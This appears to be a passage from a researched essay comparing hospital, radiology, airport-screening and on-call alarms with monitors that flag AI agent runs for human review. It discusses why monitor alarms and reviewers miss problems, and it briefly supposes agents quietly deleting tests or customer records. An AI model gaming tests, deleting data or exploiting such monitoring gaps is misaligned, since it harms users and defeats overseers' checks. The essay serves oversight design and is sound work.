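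Matching is a poor strategy when the alarms look alike. Let $p$ be the predictive value, $V$ the value of finding a problem, $C$ the cost of a check, and $r$ the share of alarms that somebody checks. The average gain per alarm is

$$r\,(pV - C).$$

Reviewers should check every alarm ($r = 1$) if $pV$ is larger than $C$, and none ($r = 0$) if it is smaller. The only reason to check just some of them is a lack of time. At the invented company, where one alarm in 12 is true, reviewers who matched their checking rate to that fraction would read about 18 of the 218 flagged runs. If they chose these at random, they would find one or two of the 18 problems among the flagged runs. The monitor would still have a hit rate of 90%, but the monitor and reviewers together would catch only about 7% of all problems.

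Nurses do better than this because they can tell their alarms apart. Someone who knows that one baby's oxygen alarm matters more than another's should answer alarms selectively. A reviewer who receives only scores has no other information for choosing which alarms to answer.

A monitor affects what people do when it is silent as well as when it sounds an alarm. Joachim Meyer called acting on an alarm "compliance" and trusting the monitor's silence "reliance". In theory, false alarms reduce compliance and missed problems reduce reliance. Dixon and Wickens later found support for this in experiments with simulated drones. If a monitor often misses problems, the person using it has to keep checking the original data, which takes attention away from other work.

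This can make misses more harmful than false alarms. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had 12 student pilots use a joystick to keep a cursor on target, as a stand-in for flying, while they watched a small display of nearby aircraft. An alert warned of aircraft on course to come too close. The basic version missed 10 of 46 such conflicts and gave false alarms for 10 of 34 harmless aircraft. Twelve other pilots used an alert with a lower threshold, which missed 4 of 40 conflicts but gave false alarms for 16 of 40 harmless aircraft.

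The pilots with more false alarms did better at both tasks. Their tracking error was 11% lower, probably because they could ignore the traffic display while the alert was silent. They were also much better at telling conflicts from harmless aircraft, with a $d'$ of 3.4 against 1.9. Their alert was slightly more sensitive, but not by nearly enough to account for so large a difference. Wickens and Colcombe couldn't fully explain it, but they suspect that these pilots took a little longer to turn to the display, by which time the conflict was easier to see.

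The cry-wolf effect was small. Responses were about a second slower with the lower threshold, and only in some conditions. With a plain yes-or-no alert, the pilots complied more when false alarms were more common, which the theory does not predict. A third setting, in which the alert could also indicate a possible conflict, brought no general benefit and sometimes made performance worse. These results give companies little reason to expect that adding a "maybe" category to their alarms will prevent fatigue.

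About 70% of the alerts in the second group were true. Wickens and Colcombe advise caution about applying their result where the share of true alerts is well below half, as it is in intensive care and at the invented company. The company's reviewers also have no traffic display to check. They never open the unflagged runs and rely completely on the monitor, so the two problems it misses each day go unnoticed and take up none of their attention. Lowering the threshold would catch some of these problems, but it wouldn't free the reviewers' attention as it did the pilots'.

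### Which device is sounding?

Hospital staff who can't locate an alarm may not know which machine is making the noise. Fernandes and colleagues cite evidence that the number of alarm signals in intensive care rose from at most six per patient in 1983 to more than 40 in 2011. They also describe a test in which intensive-care nurses could identify between 9 and 14 of the 23 alarm sounds on their own unit. In *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*, Bridi, Louro and Silva (2014) recorded 426 alarms in 40 hours on a heart unit, nearly half of them from pumps, ventilators and other devices rather than monitors.

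Sowan and colleagues surveyed all 39 nurses on a heart and transplant unit in Texas. When several devices were attached to a patient, 73% said it could be confusing to tell which one was sounding an alarm, compared with 51% of the roughly 3,900 people who answered the same question in a national survey. The Texas unit had installed new monitors less than three months earlier, which may have added to the confusion. Nurses in the Dutch unit, by contrast, reported that they could identify the equipment by ear.

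A later test supports these opinions. Sowan, Staggers and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, asked 30 intensive-care nurses to carry out 40 common tasks on the monitor they used at work. Only nine confirmed which blood-pressure reading had set off an alarm. Six traced a different alarm by checking the link between the bedside monitor and the portable one used for moving patients. Half could deal with a false heart-rhythm alarm. The nurses already knew which bed and which machine the alarm came from, but most could not locate the problem more precisely, although the monitor held the information.

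Drew and colleagues also found that monitors sometimes did not display the evidence a nurse needed to dismiss a false alarm. The monitors in their study recorded seven traces of the heart's electrical activity but normally displayed two. In 8 of the 51 false alarms for ventricular fibrillation, only one trace was clean enough to show that the heart was beating normally, and often that trace was not on the screen. A nurse who thought to print all seven traces could have dismissed the alarm.

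Edworthy and colleagues reported in 2017 that listeners could recognise and locate purpose-designed alarm sounds more easily than the tones in the international standard of the time. A company's reviewers don't have trouble locating an alarm, since each one comes with a run number, but they may well have the same problem the nurses had with their monitors. A long log can contain the line that would clear an alarm, but the reviewer may not know to look for it.

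### Do fewer alarms help?

Hospitals can remove many alarms quite easily. One patient in the count by Drew and colleagues had a persistent irregular heartbeat that averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the alarm limit was 130. The monitor produced 211 alarms an hour for six days. The nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and turned the rhythm alarm into a silent message.

Waiting before notifying a nurse screens out alarms that end by themselves during the wait, but it also delays notification of true emergencies. In the heart unit at the same hospital, 80% of alarms for one change in the electrical trace ended within 30 seconds. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* reports that 67% of lower-priority oxygen alarms resolved without anyone silencing them. Fernandes and colleagues, drawing on a review by Winters and others, report that delays cut false alarms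 by 25% to 67%, and that various measures cut the total number of alarms by 18.5% to 89%.

It is harder to establish whether staff then respond better. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (2018), Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues had 30 nurses and nursing assistants look after mannequins in a simulated ward. Half received 18 alarms. The other half received 11, because the researchers had adjusted the settings to the patient and removed seven alarms that needed no action. The group with fewer alarms dealt with 87% of them, compared with 69% in the other group, handled 2.6% wrongly, compared with 9.5%, and rated the work as less demanding.

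The rise from 69% to 87% is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants dealt with about 12 of 18 alarms in one group and between 9 and 10 of 11 in the other. Eight alarms in each set needed action, so participants could have dealt with all eight under both settings and skipped fewer unimportant ones only because there were fewer to skip. The lower error rate and workload are more encouraging.

In real intensive care units, the gains have been modest. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that nurses responded effectively to 39% of alarms before they received a manual on managing alarms and to 47% afterwards. An effective response meant checking the alarm, interpreting it, and then acting or informing a doctor.

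None of these results shows that patients did better. A hospital that cut its alarms by 89% may have become safer, or it may have removed some alarms that mattered. Researchers would have to count harm to patients to find out, and such harm is rare enough that they would need a very large trial. In the month that Drew and colleagues studied, 17 of 461 patients had a cardiac or respiratory arrest, so even a substantial improvement on those five units could easily look like chance.

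The newest review, *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026), is inconclusive. It covers 13 studies in which nurses linked alarms to headaches, exhaustion, anxiety and unfinished work. In one study, 93% said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. The review included studies regardless of quality and excluded those mainly about managing alarms. Much of it relies on nurses' own reports, which are good evidence that alarms make the job unpleasant but weaker evidence about missed emergencies.

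*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* points out that researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue. Nobody has established how closely it follows the number of alarms, either. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 nurses at a German hospital in 2024, found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between nurses who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. The survey was small and could have missed a real difference, but one would expect some sign of it if fatigue simply built up with exposure.

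### From the bedside to the agent's log

Alarm fatigue can mean exhaustion from noise and interruption, or learning that an alarm probably means nothing. People who review AI runs are unlikely to be exhausted in the same way. At the rate Drew and colleagues measured, a nurse with two intensive-care beds would hear about 187 alarms in a 12-hour shift. At the invented company, 17 reviewers share 218 alarms a day, or about 13 each, and the alarms arrive silently in a queue.

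Like hospital staff, reviewers who receive too many alarms probably learn to expect that nothing is wrong, and the time each check takes could make this worse. A nurse can often dismiss an alarm by glancing at a screen or through a door. A reviewer needs 40 minutes to clear a sound run, so one person can't properly check even 13 alarms in a day and is more tempted to skip one.

A fast response matters less once an agent's run is over. In the Dutch study, the typical low-oxygen alarm lasted 10 seconds, and nurses who came within 90 seconds typically took 56 seconds, so the episode was often over when they arrived. If a run has finished and the company has held back the code, a reviewer can start an hour late without losing anything, because the log doesn't change. But if the agent is still working and can delete files or send messages, the reviewer, like the nurses, may arrive too late.

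The nurses' skill at choosing among alarms may not carry over at all to people reviewing agent runs. The nurses knew their patients, could look up a waveform in seconds, and had watched the same baby set off the same alarm many times. A reviewer is usually seeing a run for the first time, and the score of 0.91 doesn't show whether the agent had access to customers' payments or was tidying up comments. The company could tell the reviewer this without knowing where in the run the problem is, which would provide some of the context the nurses had.

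Reviewers also get worse feedback than nurses. A nurse who enters the room and sees a pink, comfortable baby knows that the alarm required no action. A reviewer who reads 40 steps and finds no problem can't tell whether the alarm was false or they missed the problem, and will usually blame the monitor. If the company's reviewers recognise 80% of the problems they read, one alarm in 15 will seem true to them instead of one in 12. If they also give up halfway through each run that looks clean, about one in 30 will. If they then match their effort to the share of alarms that seem true, they will check fewer alarms, even though the monitor is no less accurate than before.

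## Where are alarms without a location used on purpose, and do they help?

Bedside monitors produce far more alarms than anyone planned, but in other settings people have deliberately chosen alarms without a location and built a response around them. Hospitals use them for patients who are getting worse for reasons nobody has found yet. Radiology departments use them to decide which scan to read first, and software companies use them to wake engineers at night. Alarms without a location should be most likely to help in these settings, because people have planned how to respond to them.

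### How an early-warning score works

Patients on ordinary wards often have abnormal readings for hours before their heart stops or they need intensive care. An early-warning score combines those readings into one number. Ambulance services and acute hospitals in England must use NEWS2, a score from the Royal College of Physicians (2017). A nurse measures the patient's breathing rate, blood oxygen, systolic (upper) blood pressure, pulse and temperature, and checks whether the patient is alert or newly confused. Each of these six items adds up to 3 points, depending on how far it is from normal. Needing extra oxygen adds 2 points, so the total runs from 0 to 20.

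A fully alert patient who breathes 22 times a minute (2 points) and has an oxygen level of 95%, a systolic pressure of 105, a pulse of 104 and a temperature of 38.4°C (1 point each) scores 6. Pneumonia or an infected surgical wound could produce these readings. GPnotebook, a reference site for doctors, points out that a high score does not provide a diagnosis but helps staff identify a patient who needs urgent review.

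The score determines who has to come and how soon. The table condenses the college's chart, *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017).

| Score | Repeat the readings | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least every 12 hours | Routine monitoring |
| 1–4 | At least every 4–6 hours | A nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to call for more help |
| 3 for any single item | At least hourly | The patient's doctors review the case |
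| 5–6 | At least hourly | Urgent assessment by staff trained in acute illness |
| 7 or more | Continuously | Emergency assessment by a team with critical-care skills, and possibly a move to intensive care |

None of these responses depends on the cause. The doctor who comes to the bedside will examine the patient and order tests to look for it. The college also wants response teams to be available day and night, with no other duties. It advises staff who are worried about a patient to call for help whatever the score.

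A NEWS2 score is more informative than the coding monitor's score of 0.91, because the nurse can see which readings produced the total. If most of the points come from breathing and oxygen, the doctor will probably check the lungs first.

### Do patients do better?

*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005), the first randomised trial across many hospitals, found no clear benefit from these teams. The investigators assigned 12 Australian hospitals to set up an emergency team and 11 to carry on as before. Ward staff could call the team if they were seriously worried about a patient, or if the patient met one of several criteria, such as a pulse above 140. Hospitals with the new teams had 8.7 calls for an emergency team per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the other hospitals. Their combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and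 unplanned transfers to intensive care was 5.31 per 1,000 admissions, compared with 5.86. That difference could easily be chance, as the results are compatible with anything from 2.4 fewer to 1.9 more of these events per 1,000 admissions.

One likely reason is that staff often didn't call the team when patients met the criteria. They called it for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. *Six year audit of cardiac arrests and medical emergency team calls* lists other explanations from the investigators: the trial may have been too short or too small, and the cardiac arrest team in the control hospitals often did the same job as the new teams.

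Two later studies suggest that more or earlier calls would have helped, but neither is strong evidence. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* reports fewer deaths at a hospital that spent 12 months preparing (MERIT hospitals spent four) and whose staff called the team 5.6 times as often as staff in MERIT. But that ratio compares surgical patients with all admissions, and surgical patients may need more calls anyway. *The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events* reanalysed the MERIT data and found fewer adverse events where a larger share of calls came early. It counted a call as early if it was not associated with a cardiac arrest or death, so the share of early calls tends to rise when arrests fall for any reason, even if calling early does nothing.

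During the MERIT trial, cardiac arrests fell from 2.08 to 1.47 per 1,000 admissions, and they fell both in hospitals with new teams and in those without. Without the control group, the improvement would have looked like an effect of the teams.

Much of the evidence on NEWS has this weakness. Scott, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, found 20 studies that compared using the score with not using it, and 17 of them were before-and-after comparisons with no control group. Across the eleven studies they could combine, the odds of dying in hospital were 21% lower with the score. They rate this as low-certainty evidence and found only one randomised trial. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* is more sceptical, arguing that a score has to add something to what staff can already see and could otherwise distract them.

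The best result comes from Kaiser Permanente, a health system whose Northern California hospitals use a statistical model instead of a hand-calculated score. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the model. Every hour, the model uses a patient's laboratory results, vital signs and medical history to estimate the risk of death on the ward or an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. It raises an alert when the risk reaches 8%. At that threshold, it catches only 49% of deteriorations, and a hospital with 350 ward patients gets about ten new alerts a day.

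To avoid alarm fatigue, Kaiser sends the alerts to a specially trained remote nurse instead of ward staff. The remote nurse reads the patient's chart and contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who has no assigned patients. The rapid-response nurse does a structured assessment and contacts the patient's doctor, who can start a rescue plan or ask for urgent palliative care. The remote nurse then follows the case to make sure staff complete the steps.

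Kaiser introduced the system at 19 hospitals, one after another, so Escobar and colleagues could compare patients who triggered an alert with patients who would have triggered one if their hospital had already had the system. Within 30 days, 15.8% of the patients with the system had died, compared with 20.4% of those without it. After adjustment for severity of illness, trends over time and other differences, the risk of death was 16% lower with the system. That amounts to about three deaths avoided per 1,000 eligible patients, including those who never triggered an alert.

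This was not a randomised trial, and practical considerations largely determined the order in which hospitals joined. Escobar and colleagues also found no clear change in treatment or monitoring that would explain the lower death rate, and they can't rule out a broad change in hospital culture. Deaths among patients who never reached the threshold hardly changed, which counts somewhat against a general improvement in care. But a culture that had become more attentive to deteriorating patients in particular would produce the same pattern.

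Similar systems elsewhere have done less well. Escobar and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Kollef and others in which automated alerts shortened hospital stays but did not change deaths or transfers to intensive care. The trial had 571 patients, but it would have needed roughly 2,200 in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect as large as Kaiser's. In a larger study by Bedoya and others, of about 85,000 patients, an automated alert went to the patient's own nurse when NEWS reached 7. Deaths and transfers to intensive care did not change, and the nurses largely ignored the score, even though the hospital had trained them to respond to it.

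### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. It seems well suited to an alarm without a location, because doctors can start broad antibiotics and fluids before they know where the infection is. Epic Systems, which makes medical-records software, sold hundreds of American hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) checked the model's scores against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, a hit rate of 33%. These figures imply that its false-alarm rate was 17% and that one alert in eight was true. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost the same hit and false-alarm rates on the software runs in TRAVERSE.

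Even the true alerts were often of little use. Only 183 of them, or one in 38 of all alerts, were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time. These alerts were the most likely to have given a doctor reason to do something new.

Epic had reported much better results. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers attributed the difference to how each side defined sepsis and its onset. The researcher considered Epic's definition, which was based on billing codes, too imprecise. The model's performance also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the area under its ROC curve ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 in outside tests.

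Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on about 227,000 hospital visits in four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Its area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it outperformed the first version at every site. But with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts but did not make them more accurate.

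If an alert counts as correct when sepsis develops at any later point in the stay, the number of alerts per case falls to between 4 and 8. Wong and colleagues suggest that this could suit slower responses, such as putting a patient on a watch list. The alert may still be too inaccurate to justify calling a doctor to the bedside at once. Their study did not measure whether patients did better.

Two randomised trials of sepsis alerts had encouraging results. In 2022, Tarabichi and colleagues reported a trial in the emergency department of MetroHealth in Cleveland, which then used the first version of Epic's sepsis model. When the alert went to the treating clinicians and a pharmacist, patients typically received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours without it, and spent more days alive and out of hospital. In 2024, Arabi and colleagues reported a larger trial in five Saudi hospitals,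 which switched on a simple electronic sepsis screen ward by ward in random order. Among about 60,000 patients, the adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the screen.

The Cleveland result is surprising because the model performed so poorly in Michigan. The model may have been more accurate in Cleveland, but the pharmacist probably helped too. A pharmacist who receives a sepsis alert can start preparing antibiotics with the doctor without first finding the infection.

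### Scans that move up the queue

American regulations include a class of alarms without a location. FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) covers software that looks for an urgent condition in a scan and notifies chosen clinicians that the scan needs review. By definition, the software does not mark the original image or direct attention to a place in it. It also leaves every scan in the reading queue, and normal care remains the default for all patients. FDA's *Product Classification* adds that the software gives no information from its analysis beyond the triage or notification.

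The first product in the class, Viz.ai's ContaCT, alerts specialists to a possible stroke caused by a blocked large artery. Its alerts don't give a location, but they do suggest a diagnosis, so the specialist who opens the scan knows what to look for.

Software that marks suspicious areas is also legal, but it belongs to a separate class with its own rules. The FDA does not explicitly explain the boundary, but its list of risks makes the reason fairly clear. One risk is that doctors will use a triage result to help make a diagnosis, which is not its purpose. If the software only reorders the queue, a radiologist still has to read the whole scan and make the diagnosis, so the main harm from a false alarm is that other patients wait longer. A patient whom the software misses also waits longer but still gets a reading. A mark on the image could influence the diagnosis itself, so the maker of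 marking software has to show that it helps people read scans. The maker of triage software has to show effective triage, for example by measuring how much sooner clinicians review urgent scans.

Thompson, Levine and colleagues at the FDA used queueing theory in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) to calculate how much waiting time such software can save. In one of their cases, a single radiologist takes 10 minutes per scan on average and is busy 80% of the time. One scan in ten shows the urgent condition. The software flags 95% of these scans and wrongly flags 12% of the others.

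Let $T$ be the average reading time and $\rho$ the share of time that the radiologist is busy. If scans arrive at random and reading times vary in the way the model assumes, the average wait without the software is

$$W = T\,\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10 \times \frac{0.8}{0.2} = 40 \text{ minutes}.$$

The software flags $0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.12 = 20.3\%$ of scans. The radiologist drops other work for a flagged scan, so flagged scans wait only for one another. They take up $0.203 \times 0.8 = 16.2\%$ of the radiologist's time, and their average wait is

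$$W_{+} = 10 \times \frac{0.162}{1-0.162} \approx 1.9 \text{ minutes}.$$

Reordering the queue doesn't make anyone read faster, so the average over all scans stays at 40 minutes, and unflagged scans have to wait about 49.7. A patient with the urgent condition has a 95% chance of the short wait and a 5% chance of the long one:

$$W_D = 0.95 \times 1.9 + 0.05 \times 49.7 \approx 4.3 \text{ minutes}.$$

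The software therefore shortens these patients' wait by about 36 minutes on average, which matches Thompson and colleagues' plot for this case. (Their text gives "about an hour" for an almost identical case, which can't be right if the original wait was 40 minutes.) Patients without the condition wait 4 minutes longer on average, and the 1 in 20 urgent patients whom the software misses wait 10 minutes longer.

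The time saved depends heavily on the setting. If the radiologist is busy only 30% of the time, the average wait is 4.3 minutes, so no software can save more than that. If the radiologist finishes the current scan before opening a flagged one, the time saved in the busy clinic falls from 36 minutes to about 29. Flagging every scan saves no time, because the order of the queue stays the same.

The calculation applies to AI agents only if people eventually read every run, so it doesn't apply to the company with 10,000 runs a day, where nobody reads the unflagged ones. Suppose instead that a small firm has one reviewer who reads every run before release, takes 40 minutes over each and is busy 80% of the time. Runs would wait 160 minutes on average. With the invented monitor's hit rate of 90% and false-alarm rate of 2%, putting flagged runs first would cut the average wait for a bad run to about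 17 minutes.

Studies in working hospitals have found smaller time savings or none. O'Neill and colleagues (2021) introduced brain-bleed detection software at a busy academic practice in three stages. In the first, a pop-up on a side screen announced flagged scans, and in the second, a mark appeared beside them in the reading list. Neither affected waiting times. In the third, flagged scans moved up the list and waited about 12 minutes, compared with about 15 for unflagged scans. The gain was largest for scans ordered as routine, presumably because doctors had already marked many of the other bleeding cases as urgent.

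Savage and colleagues (2024) tested triage software for bleeding on nearly 10,000 head scans and found no significant change in how soon radiologists finished their reports on scans with bleeding. But in a randomised trial at four stroke centres in Houston, Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues (2023) found that automated alerts about blocked arteries shortened the time from arrival to the start of clot removal by about 11 minutes. Those alerts went to the phones of the whole stroke team, so people other than the radiologist could start preparing at once.

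### Waking an engineer without naming the fault

Large websites alert on-call engineers, day or night, when something goes wrong. In a chapter of *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers, Rob Ewaschuk distinguishes symptoms (what is broken) from causes (why). Engineers who follow this approach set alerts mainly for symptoms that users notice, such as failed payments or slow loading, and keep most information about causes on dashboards to consult after an alert.

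Suppose a payment service runs on ten servers and one of them crashes at 3 a.m. If the other nine can handle the traffic, no customer notices, and an alarm about the crash wakes an engineer for a repair that could wait until morning. If a shared database fails instead, alarms on suspected causes could go off for every program that depends on it. An alarm on the share of failed payments stays silent in the first case and sounds once in the second. It also catches faults nobody anticipated, because it goes off regardless of why the payments fail.

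Google's later *Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) shows how to choose a threshold. If a service's target is for 99.9% of requests to succeed over 30 days, 0.1% of them can fail. The workbook suggests paging when failures run at 14.4 times that rate for an hour, which uses up 2% of the month's allowed failures. The threshold needs plenty of traffic to work well, because a service that handles ten requests an hour would cross it after a single failure.

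The approach also depends on engineers being able to act before they know the cause. They can often undo the latest release or send traffic to another data centre, then look for the fault in the logs once the service is working again. Without such remedies, an engineer paged with only a symptom would have to search for the cause while the service was still down.

Some faults produce no symptoms until it is too late. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a site that stores software projects, accidentally deleted the main database. The team then discovered that its regular backups had not been working, and the site lost about six hours of data. No user could have noticed the broken backups beforehand, so only an alarm on the backups would have helped. Ewaschuk's advice allows alarms for such cases, such as a page when a disk is about to fill up.

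The argument for symptom paging rests on engineers' experience, not on trials, but it is persuasive for the faults it was meant for. It gives less support to a suspicion score for an AI agent. When 5% of payments are failing, an engineer who doesn't know the cause can still be nearly certain that customers are being harmed, but a reviewer who sees a score of 0.91 can't be that sure the agent has done any harm. An agent that quietly deletes a test is also more like the broken backups than the failed payments, because nothing looks wrong to users.

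### What the successes share

In every case where these alarms helped, people could take a useful first step without knowing the location or the cause. The rapid-response nurse assesses the patient, the radiologist reads the flagged scan next, and the engineer undoes the latest release. But this can't fully explain the successes, because most of the failures had a first step too. The MERIT hospitals had an emergency team ready to come, and the nurses in Bedoya's study were trained to respond.

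The failures differ from the successes more clearly in whether anyone took the step. In MERIT, staff didn't call the team for most of the patients who met the criteria and went on to intensive care, and the nurses in Bedoya's study largely ignored their alerts. At Kaiser, remote nurses were responsible for responding to alerts and checked that the ward followed through. The study by O'Neill and colleagues is the cleanest test, because the software and the practice stayed the same. Flagged scans waited less only once the response no longer depended on a radiologist noticing a flag and choosing to act on it.

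Two results don't fit so well. Kollef's alerts went to a rapid-response team, much as Kaiser's do, but deaths did not fall, although the trial was too small to be conclusive. Savage and colleagues found that software designed to speed up urgent scans made no significant difference to reporting times. One possible reason, suggested by queueing theory, is that urgent scans were not waiting long anyway.

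Accuracy seems to matter less than expected. Kaiser's model misses half of all deteriorations, and an alert at its threshold has an 8% chance of being followed by one, about the same as the chance that an alarm is true at the invented company. Kaiser can tolerate this partly because a nurse can quickly review the chart after an alert, and patients go on to each further check only if they still cause concern. Ward staff also still care for the patients the model misses.

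These features come from fewer than a dozen systems that differ in many other ways, and patterns are easy to find once the results are known. Kaiser's success may be due as much to well-staffed response teams as to how it handles alerts. Its 21 hospitals share the cost of the remote nurses, and Escobar and colleagues doubt that many other hospitals could afford to do the same.

The invented company could easily copy some of this by automatically holding back the code from any flagged run, so that the first response would not depend on a tired reviewer. The rest would be harder to copy, because the company's next check takes 40 minutes and its unflagged runs get no other attention.

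## Do people find problems better when the alarm points to the place?

Holding back the code from every flagged run would give the invented company time, but a reviewer would still have to find the fault. A monitor that points to a step should make the search easier. Psychologists have tested the same idea on people who search X-ray images of luggage. They call a warning that a bag contains a weapon an indirect cue, and a frame around the suspected weapon a direct cue. Some frames are miscues, which surround a harmless object while the real weapon is elsewhere in the bag.

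### Knives and guns in X-rayed bags

Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in visual inspection tasks*, asked 140 people to look for prohibited items in X-ray images of cabin luggage. Twenty worked without help, and the others had an aid that gave indirect cues, gave direct cues, or let them choose either type or no cue. Each aid had a more reliable and a less reliable version. Direct cues had a clear advantage in detection and speed. Higher reliability also improved performance and increased trust in the aid. People who could choose their cues used the option only to pick the setting they liked, and did not benefit from it.

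An earlier experiment suggests that making an alarm more accurate doesn't help people much if the alarm gives no location. In *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task* (Goh, 2005), some participants saw a green circle around the suspected weapon and others saw a green border around the whole image. People did not do much better with a more reliable border, but reliability did make a difference with the circle. One plausible reason is that people can check the object inside a circle, whereas if they see a border and find no weapon, they can't tell whether the aid was wrong or they overlooked something. If reviewers of agent runs behave the same way, a company that halves its monitor's false-alarm rate may gain less than the increase in predictive value would suggest, unless the alarms also give a location.

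Goh then took the aid away for a second session. People who had used an aid did better than people who had never had one, and those who had used the more reliable circle gained the most. Eye tracking showed that people with the circle had spent longer looking at the weapons, which may have taught them what weapons look like on an X-ray. A reviewer who keeps getting correct step numbers might likewise learn to recognise faults.

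An alarm without a location can even make people less accurate. In the luggage experiment by Rieger and colleagues, novices searched half of their bags alone and half with an aid that indicated whether a bag contained a threat, but not where, and was right 85% of the time. They judged 88.3% of bags correctly alone and 86.3% with the aid. Their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell weapons from other objects, did not reliably change. But the aid made them more willing to answer "weapon", and because most of its errors were false alarms, this lowered their accuracy.

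Yet the aid's "no threat" verdicts were useful. It gave 23 of them in each block of 60 bags, and 22 were correct. A participant who accepted all of those verdicts, ignored every warning, and judged the other 37 bags as well as participants did without the aid would have scored about 92%. Participants searched weapon-free bags less thoroughly when they had the aid, but they didn't rely on its "no threat" verdicts enough to benefit. Nobody in this experiment received direct cues, so it can't show whether a location would have helped.

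Experience affects how much people gain. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which 30 certified airport screeners and 30 students looked for guns and knives. Half of each group had an aid that they could set to direct cues, indirect cues or no cues. Anyone who reported a weapon had to click on it, so the researchers could check whether it was the real one.

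| Group | Measure | Without aid | With aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Sensitivity (d′) | 1.15 | 1.49 |
| Students | Weapons correctly marked | 42% | 57% |
| Screeners | Sensitivity (d′) | 2.29 | 2.33 |
| Screeners | Weapons correctly marked | 74% | 78% |

The students improved on both measures, while the screeners' small gains could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups' gains was statistically significant for marking weapons but not for sensitivity (p = 0.060). Because participants chose their own cues, and three of the 15 screeners with the aid never switched it on, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of showing a location. Chavaillaz and colleagues suspect that screeners used the aid to confirm what they already thought, while students used it to decide. Professionals also find guns and knives fairly easy to spot, and might gain more from help with harder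 items. At the payment company, a step number would probably help a reviewer who has never seen the code more than it would help the engineer who wrote it.

### When the mark is in the wrong place

A direct cue that marks the wrong object can do harm. In an experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan, students missed most of the knives when the aid marked something else in the bag. Professionals are harder to mislead, but Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues found in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (2025) that wrong marks affect them too.

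They analysed results from 99 working screeners, who each had 15 seconds per bag to look for bombs, guns and knives. The aid looked only for explosives, as such systems do at many airports. For every screener, it put a red frame around 48 of the 64 bombs and around 32 things that weren't bombs. For the first group, all 32 wrong frames appeared in harmless bags. For the second, they all appeared in bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image. The third group saw 16 of each.

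Screeners in the second and third groups found a smaller share of the knives than those in the first, by about 8 percentage points. This probably understates the effect of a misplaced frame, because only half of the second group's knife bags had one. If those frames caused the whole difference, they lowered detection in the affected bags by around 16 points. The third group did no better than the second, although only a quarter of its knife bags had a misplaced frame. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners in the second group may have learned to keep looking after a misplaced frame, because it always meant that there was a weapon elsewhere in the bag. In the third group, a bag with a misplaced frame could also be harmless.

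The screeners knew that miscues could happen, and they recognised many of them. They found 90% to 93% of the bombs, although the aid had framed only 75%, so they were also searching for themselves. Huegli and colleagues found no evidence that the groups differed in speed. The effect on guns was smaller and less consistent. Every group used the aid, so the experiment doesn't show that an aid with miscues is worse than no aid.

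Something similar could happen with an AI monitor that looks for one kind of problem. A monitor for cheating might mark step 12, where the agent edited a test for a legitimate reason. The reviewer might then clear step 12 and close the case, and nobody would notice that the agent deleted customer records at step 31. In TRAVERSE, more than half of the unsafe actions fell on steps without a labelled mistake, which shows that different kinds of problem can easily occur at different steps. Huegli and colleagues recommend a second inspection for every bag with an explosives alarm, whatever the first screener thinks of the frame.

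Kunar (2022) tested marks on mammograms (breast X-rays) in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. University volunteers without medical training learned to recognise a cancer and then judged 1,000 images in each condition. Kunar had inserted a cancer into 100 of each 1,000. A red box marked the cancer in 60 of those 100 images, marked healthy tissue in 20 and did not appear in the other 20. It also appeared in a quarter of the 900 healthy images.

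People missed the fewest cancers when the box was in the right place, more when it was in the wrong place, and the most when there was no box. A misplaced box still works as an alarm for the whole image, and it makes people readier to answer "cancer". The volunteers never had to show where the cancer was, so some of them may have got credit for mistaking the healthy tissue in the box for a cancer. A clinic would call the patient back even after that mistake and could still find the real cancer. But if an alarm points to a harmless step in code, a reviewer confirms it and the engineer repairs that step, the real fault stays in the code.

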